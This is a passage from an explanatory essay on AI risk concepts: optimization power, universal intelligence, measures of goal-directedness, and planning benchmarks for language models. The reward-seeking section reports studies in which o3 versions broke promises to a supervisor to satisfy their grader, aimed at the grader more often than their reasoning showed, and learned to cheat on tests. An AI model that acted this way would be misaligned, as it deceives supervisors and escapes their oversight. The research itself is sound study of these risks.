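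One could also count the possible messages. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 2^143 ways to fill 30 characters. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, only about 2^30 of those are ordinary English. A machine whose only goal is to write ordinary English therefore reaches about 113 bits with one remark of that length. Yudkowsky also applies the measure to text, giving the example of rearranging the letters in a book at random until they make a play as good as Shakespeare's.

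A small amount of optimization can also have an enormous effect. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it the right way takes one bit of optimization, the same as winning one game against a psychology student.

Yudkowsky says that the calculation requires a "measure", a rule for how much each possible outcome counts. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* makes explicit that nobody can quantify optimization without first fixing the possible outcomes, their probabilities and the objectives. Others have looked for a better formula. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) lists conditions that a good one should meet, and includes a proof that strongly limits which formulas could meet most of them. One formula that meets most of them is expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted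 by their probability. The post takes this as moderately strong evidence that no formula meets every condition.

The measure still works when the possible outcomes are the same. If two machines search the same 1,024 timetables for good ones, the one with more bits did better. But bits from a judge's choice can't be compared with bits from gaining control of a power station. Losing control of the power station is worrying because people would have tried to prevent it and failed. No formula determines which outcomes matter, so someone has to specify them before judging danger.

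In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky and MIRI answer that intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. This ratio seems right for measuring intelligence but less so for measuring danger, because a wasteful machine with a huge data centre could do more harm than an efficient one on a laptop.

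The measure also requires knowing what the system prefers. Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour could be explained as a successful attempt to get exactly what happened. If thirty coin flips give a jumbled sequence, perhaps somebody wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should credit a system with preferences only when this helps us predict what it will do next, and when no simpler description does as well. If a coin always lands heads, we can predict the next flip without supposing that the coin wants to land heads. Measures of goal-directedness try to make this idea precise. The calculation that gives a single bit for a Turing-test win also depends on a preference, because it assumes that the machine's goal is to be picked.

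### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter approached the problem from the other direction. They collected many definitions of intelligence and found that they tended towards "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as MIRI quotes them. Their 2007 formula for this is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

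The symbol π stands for the agent's rule for choosing actions. Each μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, such as a maze or a game of chess. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Υ is the agent's total score.

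Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that gets full reward in the first and nothing in the second scores 0.125. A generalist that gets a reward of 0.9 in each environment scores higher, at about 0.141. The real formula adds up infinitely many environments, and no program can calculate K for all of them, so nobody can work out an exact score.

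Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence sums a machine's performance across many environments, and a conversation with a judge is only one kind. A machine that did well only in such conversations would score little in the others. Legg and Hutter criticised the Turing test for measuring how human a machine seems more than how intelligent it is, so a very intelligent machine unlike any human could fail.

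Their formula has a weakness similar to Yudkowsky's, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a chat with a human judge takes only two or three bits to specify, and conversation would dominate the score. Hibbard (2008) proved that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

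The formula also leaves out any goals of the agent's own. The rewards come from the environment, so a high score shows that the agent can pursue many goals set for it, but not which goal, if any, it would pursue outside the test.

### When risk theorists trusted a single test

People worried about AI have sometimes considered the Turing test. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, also from 2013, lists four working definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. One is a version of the Turing test from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. To win the top prize, a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and images.

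The other definitions require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, earn a university degree, or do economically important jobs. The MIRI author listed the Turing test first, in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty, and preferred the test about jobs. Yudkowsky's 2016 remark about a one-hour test of every human ability is another exception.

In 1976 Good wrongly predicted that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" an ultraintelligent machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, yet MIRI still thought in 2013 that AGI was probably decades away. Chess requires far more planning than small talk does, but replacing the Turing test with a test of planning could still mislead us, because a machine can plan brilliantly in one narrow domain and nowhere else. Russell thinks abilities vary too much for a single scale of machine intelligence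 to make sense. For example, a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, while a chess program has the opposite abilities.

### The case against the optimizer picture

Many critics accept that a powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous but doubt that developers need to build one. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argues that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task. One might design computer chips and another check the designs. Each would use a set amount of time and computing power, then stop. Together they could even speed up AI research, as in Good's intelligence explosion, without any single machine having plans of its own.

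This is a good argument because it uses the theorists' own distinction between ability and goals. If high intelligence doesn't imply any particular goal, perhaps it doesn't imply a lasting goal at all. A service that designs chips might have enormous optimization power over chip designs but no tendency to protect itself.

Drexler's argument is better as advice than as a forecast, because developers already sell systems meant to finish long jobs unaided. People could also connect limited services into a system that pursues a larger goal. Still, Drexler shows that danger depends on how people choose to build and use AI as well as on how capable it becomes.

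In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope argues that machine-learning systems differ mainly in the data they learn from, and he expects them to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, much as humans do. He is replying to Yudkowsky, who wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia". If Pope is right, we can infer little about the minds developers will build from the huge range of minds that could exist.

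Pope's objection makes the orthogonality thesis less useful for predicting what goals an AI will have, but doesn't refute it, since Bostrom claimed only that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. Bostrom also thought a machine that cared only about calculating pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That made sense if programmers would write the goal into the machine. But nobody writes a final goal into a language model, whether it's calculating pi or being kind.

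Training on human writing might make a model's motives more human, in which case its conversation would be slightly better evidence of those motives than Bostrom's argument implies. But a model can predict what people write without sharing their goals. Even human motives would be only partly reassuring, since people have often seized power and harmed others when they had the chance.

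## How goal-directedness is defined, measured and acquired

To measure a system's optimization power, one must first know what it prefers. Yudkowsky advised crediting a system with preferences only when this helps to predict it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already built a theory of mind on the same idea. One can predict an alarm clock by tracing its circuits or by assuming that it will do what it was built to do. Neither method works well for a chess program, because its calculations are too long to follow and even its makers don't know which move comes next. A player can predict its moves much better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. In his view, a system has goals to the extent that treating it as having them predicts what it does.

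By this standard, a chatbot's statement that it wants to be free counts for little. We would have much stronger evidence of that goal if assuming it let us predict what the chatbot does with an email account. Researchers have since tried to quantify such predictions.

### A mouse in a three-square grid

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness, which they illustrated with a mouse in a maze that may or may not be trying to reach some cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the definition behind it: a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that its choices match what one would predict if it were trying to bring about that outcome.

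The smallest possible maze is three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which end gets the cheese, and the mouse takes one step. Suppose it steps towards the cheese in nine trials out of ten. Someone who thinks it moves at random gives each step a probability of 0.5. Someone who thinks it wants the cheese but sometimes slips gives a step towards the cheese 0.9 and a step away 0.1. The score is the average advantage of the second prediction over the first:

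0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits per step

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that went there half the time would score 0. The score measures how predictable the mouse is given a particular goal, not how small a target it can hit. A mouse that always turned left would score 0 for reaching the cheese and 1 for reaching the left-hand end.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues asked a slightly different question, whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. Describing it as a device means specifying its response to each input, while describing it as an agent means giving a goal from which the reader can work out its actions. Bayes' rule is then used to calculate the probability of each description from the system's record. If the mouse wants cheese but slips 10 per cent of the time, its ten steps have a probability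 of about 0.039, compared with about 0.001 if it moves at random. The record is therefore about 40 times more probable under the first description, so someone who started with even odds should end up about 98 per cent sure that the mouse wants cheese.

The rule "step towards the smell" fits the mouse's ten steps as well as the goal "get the cheese" does, and with only three squares it is just as short. But in a larger maze with walls, a mouse that followed this rule would get stuck in the first dead end that smelled of cheese. A longer list of rules could give the right turn for every junction, but it would grow with the maze, while the goal would stay the same length. If the mouse finds its way round walls in mazes it has never seen, the goal is the better description. For a thermostat, the goal is never the better description, because one short rule already predicts everything it does.

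A five-minute chat is more like the three squares than the maze because it has few obstacles that would make pursuing a goal look different from following a rule. When GPT-4.5 played a bored teenager for Jones and Bergen's judges, it would probably have written almost the same messages whether its goal was to fool the judge or it was following the rule "write like the character in the prompt".

### How much of its ability a system uses

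A mouse with no sense of smell would score badly on these measures even if it was desperate for cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with what it could have achieved, given its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

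A score of 1 means that the model used its full ability, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, and towers made from randomly picked blocks average 15 centimetres. A model that could reach 17 centimetres but builds towers of 16.5 scores 0.75. A less capable model that could reach only 16 centimetres, and does, scores 1, so it is more goal-directed even though its tower is shorter.

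The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues tested each skill alone and then simulated the whole task. For the task of building a tall tower, they first asked the model to work out the height of a single block, using a measuring command that gives slightly wrong readings and can be repeated any number of times. They recorded the model's errors. The simulation then took the true heights of a set of blocks, added errors drawn from that record, stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest and noted the tower's real height. The average of 10,000 such runs shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully during the whole task as it did in the single-block test.

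They used four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Measuring |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, on paper | Listing the options, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and then build the towers, while some commands go wrong and stray Wikipedia text appears | The same, plus building |
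| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In March and April 2025, the team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on these tasks, 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The models usually failed because they stopped measuring too early. Every model took fewer readings of a block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Stopping early causes errors because the readings are so noisy. If one block is 9 centimetres tall and another 8.5, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time, while the average of nine readings does so about a tenth of the time. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that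 it should probably take several measurements, and then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It built the wrong towers. In another run, the same model measured the two most likely blocks four times each and built the best tower possible.

A model's goal-directedness score depended on how well it did relative to its skills. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers, so they scored low. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they did about as well as their skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. The order was also similar in a test where a tower kept falling and the model could give up or rebuild it, though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern there. This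 suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

Everitt and colleagues call this a measure of how willing a model is to use its abilities, which a chat test can't measure. Jones and Bergen's games don't show whether GPT-4.5, without the persona prompt, was unable to work out what convinces judges or was able to but didn't. To find out, researchers would have to test that skill alone, for example by showing the model pairs of replies and asking which one a judge would take for human.

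The method has several limits. It assumes that the model can see how the parts fit together. If it can't, a failure to plan will look like a lack of effort, although the team read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and if it stops measuring for that reason, it could look lazy while strongly pursuing a different goal. All eight models are also old now. The team tried some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, but left them out because they kept inventing the results of their own measurements.

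A high goal-directedness score isn't necessarily good. Everitt and colleagues note that people usually want goals pursued only partly. For example, a company should make money, but not by fraud. An AI has to be strongly goal-directed before it will use unsafe means to reach a distant goal, so a model that gives up after one measurement is a poor assistant but is also unlikely to take over the world.

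### Looking for the goal inside the model

A model that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not be trying to reach the exit, or it may be wrong about where the exit is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose internals OpenAI has made public. They gave it mazes as text, with the whole map visible, and asked for one step at a time.

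The model took the best step 97 per cent of the time in 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent of the time in 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key. When there were two equally short paths, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If so, a habit from training was competing with the goal in the prompt, and MacDermott's measure would give the model a modest score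 for the goal of collecting keys.

To find out how GPT-OSS-20B pictured the maze, the team trained a probe, a much smaller network that guessed what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It recovered the rough positions of the model and the goal, usually within two squares, but was vague about the walls. The team then checked the model's steps against the probe's map. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were right on this map. The team interpreted this to mean that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

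That is plausible, but some of the overlap must be luck, since two of the four possible steps are often equally good. The real maze also predicted the model's steps slightly better than the map did, at about 87 per cent against 82. If the model were using that map to choose its steps, one would expect the map to predict them better, unless the probe had misread it. Arghal and colleagues think the probe partly did, because forcing it to output a single square hides the model's uncertainty.

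Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten steps from its internal activity. It predicted the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time from activity just before the model acted, against 25 per cent for blind guessing. Activity from before the model began to reason gave only 42 per cent accuracy on the next step, but it was better for predicting longer sequences. The probe used it to predict all of the first five steps correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for blind guessing. Blind guessing is a weak baseline, however, because paths through a grid often run straight for several squares, so guessing "move right" five times in a row would also beat it.

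The evidence is weakest on how these representations affect what the model does. Andreas could change what his small network wrote by changing its internal state. GPT-OSS-20B's choices changed only when Arghal and colleagues altered its activity in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Their study found information about goals and upcoming steps inside the model, but it has not yet established that the model uses this information in the form the probes read.

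### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard think all such measures reflect how well a system fits somebody's model of it, not an objective property of the system. In one technical counterexample, a maze contains no cheese, so wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and every mouse is equally directed towards cheese. They grant that MacDermott's measure may cover this case, since it gives a score of zero for any goal the system can't affect.

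Their more serious objection is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or something yellow. All of these goals predict the same path, and one can keep adding conditions indefinitely. The problem is harder with two mice, because each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

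They also don't think that looking inside a system helps. Two systems could have the same goal and store it in different ways, and a system might not store its goal at all. They cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a sequence of steps, whatever the destination. In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 very small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

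That experiment is weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues. Separating two clouds of points is hardly a goal, and comparing the raw numbers of many different networks is much harder than following the activity of one. The objection about description is stronger and has practical consequences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. Watching it play the original levels more often would not have revealed this, because both goals led to the same behaviour there.

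But if someone moves the coin, the two descriptions make different predictions and one of them fails. An experimenter can similarly replace the cheese with yellow plastic. Such tests never narrow a goal down to a single description, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on which descriptions somebody thought to compare. Some descriptions are still better than others. They accept that the measures can be useful tools, and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, where observers can see whether a system persists without first deciding what its goal is. A rough description of the goal is often enough for judging danger. The owners of Bostrom's pi machine need to know whether it will block the off switch, and it makes little difference to them whether its goal is to compute digits or only to produce large files.

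### Whether capable systems must have goals

Some theorists have argued that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it had a goal, whatever its makers intend. Their reasoning starts with the fact that inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose a trader prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana and an apple to a cherry, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, the trader pays to swap it for the banana, then the cherry, then the apple again, and ends up with the same fruit and three pennies fewer. Anyone offering these trades can repeat them until the trader has no money left.

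In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some way of valuing the outcomes. Yudkowsky and others concluded that a very capable AI would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, because it wouldn't waste resources in ways people could spot. If maximising utility means pursuing a goal, then instrumental convergence applies, and the AI has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

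Rohin Shah, who later worked on the block towers with Everitt, replied in 2018 that the theorem rules out far less than this. He imagined a robot that does nothing but twitch. If a history of the world has a value of 1 when the robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 otherwise, then the robot maximises expected utility perfectly and no consistency theorem rules it out. Even the fruit trader is consistent if it values the act of swapping at more than a penny. Since any behaviour can be described this way, we can't predict what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. Hanson had made a similar point about the coin flips.

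Defenders can answer that nobody is worried about machines with a utility function for twitching. An AI that cares about something simple, such as money or territory, does lose some of it by being inconsistent, so a capable AI should avoid inconsistency. But this argument assumes that the AI cares about outcomes in the world, which is what it was supposed to prove. The measures described above distinguish such an AI from the twitching robot. "It values twitching" predicts the robot's behavior no better than "it twitches", so Orseau's comparison would not favor describing the robot as having a goal.

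The block tower results also suggest that ability doesn't automatically bring goal-directedness, at least in the models of early 2025. GPT-4o could build the towers but used less of its ability than some other models did. Shah's reply doesn't show that future systems will be harmless, and he didn't claim that it did. Developers may build goal-directed systems because customers want them, or training may produce them by accident. Theorems about consistent choices can't settle whether either will happen, because both depend on how people make AI.

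### What each kind of training rewards

Text prediction training scores a network only on how well it predicts the writer's next word, and the writer may be a villain in one text and a cook in the next. What happens in the world after the prediction doesn't affect the score, so this training doesn't favour any one goal across texts.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts, as measured by scoring software that researchers call the grader. A developer might give a model eight attempts to repair a faulty program, with the grader running a set of tests after each one. If three attempts pass, training makes the steps in those three more likely, whether or not any person has ever written such a repair. If one of the three passed because the model had altered the tests, training makes altering the tests more likely too.

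Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that this second kind of training now uses more computing power overall than text prediction does, with about a million different practice environments. In one of his examples, the developers of a model called Beam used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks to train it to predict text, then about 10,500 chips for another four weeks of reinforcement learning. Much of this second stage goes into generating attempts for the grader to score.

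Reinforcement learning can train a model to score highly without giving it the goal of scoring highly. The model might pick up useful habits, such as reading the error message first, and never represent the grader. It might acquire the goal its developers intended, or a different one that happens to go along with it, as the program in the video game did. All of these could earn the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one a model has learned.

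### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell two of these possibilities apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows the developers' intentions, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

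The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders at OpenAI who value honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced the same situation, in which the model had promised something to a supervisor and could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. Any difference between the copies must come from what the documents taught them.

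Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model might not believe the statement or might recognise the question as a test. In one such trial, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and users as a test and sided with the users. A judge who asks a chatbot whether it cares about its score would have the same problem.

The team used versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

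The late version had already broken its promises about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so that figure doesn't mean the documents taught it to lie. The 9 per cent is more striking, because the model mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader wanted this, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite.

A second experiment used choices of programming style that have no moral weight, such as which form of loop to write. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers more often on average, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the model's preference between them stayed flat or changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. In gpt-oss-120b,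 an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

Someone reading the models' reasoning would have caught only part of this behaviour. In tests designed to elicit it, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in roughly 30 per cent of cases but aimed their final action at the grader in roughly 40 per cent.

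The evidence is limited because these versions had none of the safety training a company would normally add before releasing a model. The definition also doesn't specify why a model aims to satisfy the grader. A high score may be its final goal or a way to protect some other goal from further training, and these would be dangerous in different ways. If a high score is the only goal, the model has no particular reason to behave well where nobody is scoring it. A model with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well until scoring no longer matters.

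The result may not hold for other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. It was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but anyone can check it, whereas o3's intermediate versions are not public. The findings may both be correct, since Olmo's training could have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect seen in o3.

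### Which habits training spreads

Variety in practice tasks might matter because it favors a general strategy over special tricks. If 10,000 tasks all involve the same kind of puzzle, training strengthens a trick that works on that puzzle thousands of times, and does the same for the more general strategy of working out what the grader checks and then doing it. If the 10,000 tasks are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of puzzle, each special trick has only ten chances to grow stronger, while the general strategy still has 10,000.

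*Physics of RL*, a blog post, turns this into a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward comes to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety, so the boundary is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team checked the framework against real training runs. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal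 with the cause.

In the toy model, variety favours seeking reward because that strategy works in many kinds of task. But doing what the user asked also works in many kinds of task, provided the graders check for it. Whether a model becomes obedient or reward-seeking therefore also depends on how often the graders reward something other than what people wanted, and on which strategy the model tends to try first. Developers who train a model in a million practice environments can't have checked every grader carefully, so reward-seeking has an advantage wherever a grader makes a mistake.

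Developers can also use reinforcement learning to strengthen traits they like. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that rewarding a set of traits it considers beneficial made its models better aligned beyond those traits. Its published models also improved on these traits between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. This is evidence against the idea that training on outcomes must produce bad goals. But a model that had learned to work out what graders want would also do well on a test of good behaviour, as long as it could tell what the test measured. To rule that out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its graders and see whether it still behaves well.

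## How planning works and why it comes apart from conversation

A system with a goal still has to find a way to reach it. Researchers built programs that could plan long before they built any that could hold a decent conversation. As late as 2023, the best chatbots talked fluently but failed most planning puzzles involving a few toy blocks. The leading models of 2026 can hold a fluent conversation and solve these puzzles.

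### Planning as search

To plan, a program needs a description of the current state, a list of possible actions, a way to predict what each action would do, and a way to judge the result. It can then compare sequences of actions and choose one. Researchers often study this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks on a table. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2024) reprints the usual rules, which let the player pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The player can move only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

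One puzzle in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) has four blocks. The blue block is on the orange one, and the red and yellow blocks are beside them on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one.

The program can start by unstacking the blue block, picking up the red one or picking up the yellow one. It predicts that if it unstacked the blue block, it would be holding that block and nothing would be on top of the orange one. It could then put the blue block on the table or stack it on any of the other three. If it chose the table, it could next pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one, which is the goal. The program has found this plan of four actions before moving any blocks.

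A program could also find this plan by listing every possible sequence of actions. There are 88 sequences of four actions, and three reach the goal. The other two put the blue block on the red or the yellow one along the way, which is allowed because the goal doesn't involve those blocks. No shorter sequence works.

After three of the four actions, the orange block still isn't on the blue one. A system that took only actions that made immediate progress would never start, so the program has to evaluate an action by what it makes possible later. Listing every sequence soon becomes impractical, because in this puzzle the number of sequences roughly triples with each extra action. If it kept tripling, there would be more than ten billion billion sequences of forty actions. Practical planning programs therefore estimate which states are promising and explore those first.

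### AlphaZero's way of choosing a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by combining this kind of search with a neural network. The state is the position on the board, and the rules determine exactly what each move does. For any position, the network estimates who will win and gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search.

Suppose the network gives a quiet rook move a probability of 40 per cent and a queen sacrifice only 3 per cent. AlphaZero first searches mainly the positions that follow the rook move. Each time it reaches a new position, the network estimates the outcome, and AlphaZero uses this estimate to update the average score of every move that led there. If the opponent has good replies to the rook move, its average falls and the search turns to other moves. It may then find that the sacrifice forces a win.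 After hundreds or thousands of these passes, AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most, which may not be the one the network first gave the highest probability.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its network so that its move probabilities came closer to the choices the search had made, and its estimates of the outcome came closer to the results of the games. Within hours it was better at chess than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world, though it could not use language and would have failed a Turing test.

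Planning is easier in board games in one respect, because the rules determine what each move does. Someone planning to ask their landlord for a new boiler, by contrast, has to predict how the landlord will react. Good search is little help if those predictions are wrong, so planning outside games also takes a lot of knowledge about the world.

### Chatbots that talked better than they planned

ELIZA picked each reply by applying rules to what the user had already typed, without considering what the user might type next. A human therapist might ask an easy question now to make a painful one possible ten minutes later. ELIZA could not plan this way, but it still fooled about a fifth of the judges in Jones and Bergen's tests.

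GPT-4 is a more interesting case because it could do so much else. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues developed *PlanBench* (2022), which tests whether language models can plan and reason about the effects of actions. It includes Blocksworld puzzles like the one above. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they gave 600 of these puzzles to GPT-4 in ordinary English, with one solved example. It solved 206, about a third.

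The researchers then disguised the puzzles by replacing the names of the actions with misleading words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The rules were the same and the prompt gave them in full, so a conventional planning program would have solved both versions equally easily. GPT-4 solved 17 of the 600 disguised puzzles, less than 3 per cent.

If GPT-4 had solved the original puzzles by working out the effects of each action, changing the words should have mattered much less. The drop suggests it relied heavily on having read about stacking blocks. It also did worse when the researchers wrote the undisguised puzzles in formal notation instead of English. Misleading words would slow a person down too, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4 did no planning. Some of its failures may also have come from losing track of the blocks. *Thinking Forward and Backward* found that language models often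 got the starting position wrong, and had them write a short summary of it before they planned.

### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kambhampati's group tested the o1 family within weeks. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), o1 solved 41.6 per cent of one set of disguised puzzles and 37.3 per cent of another, in which random strings replaced the words. This was a big improvement on GPT-4's 3 per cent. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, while o1 took well over a minute.

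PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks, and seven other kinds of puzzle, such as delivering packages or pushing boxes around a warehouse. They generated 360 new puzzles so that no model could have seen the answers, and checked every plan with a separate program. They also disguised a copy of each puzzle by replacing all the names with random strings.

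| Solver | Puzzles solved (of 360) | Disguised puzzles solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

The planner Scorpion Maidu won one of the main tracks of the most recent International Planning Competition, in 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, solved more of the ordinary puzzles than Scorpion Maidu did and came within three puzzles of its score on the disguised ones. Some of the models' plans were hundreds of steps long.

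Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised disguised puzzles from their structure. It recognised four of the eight kinds this way, and might then have used strategies it had read about. But it never recognised the other four kinds, and it solved only seven fewer of those puzzles when they were disguised. It also solved seven fewer of the kinds it recognised, so familiarity can't explain most of its success.

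The comparison also favors the language models in other ways. Scorpion Maidu ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes per puzzle, while the models needed racks of expensive chips and used far more energy. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any plan that worked, regardless of length. Conventional planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and a language model can't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find one if one exists.

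Kambhampati's group wrote in 2024 that planning cannot be "generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone", meaning by recalling and adapting plans from the training data. That claim was about ordinary language models. The newer results from reasoning models don't refute it, because those models get extra training on whether their answers are right. Kambhampati's later argument is about how reasoning models plan, not whether they can. He argues that people shouldn't treat the text these models write before answering as a record of how they reached the answer.

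Yann LeCun's objection is harder to test with puzzles. He argues that planning requires an internal model of the world that predicts what actions will do, and that systems trained mainly on text don't have a good enough one. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that do. The instructions for each puzzle spelled out the effect of every action, so Gemini's results show that a language model can search well when it is given those effects, but they don't address his objection.

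### Planning inside a model

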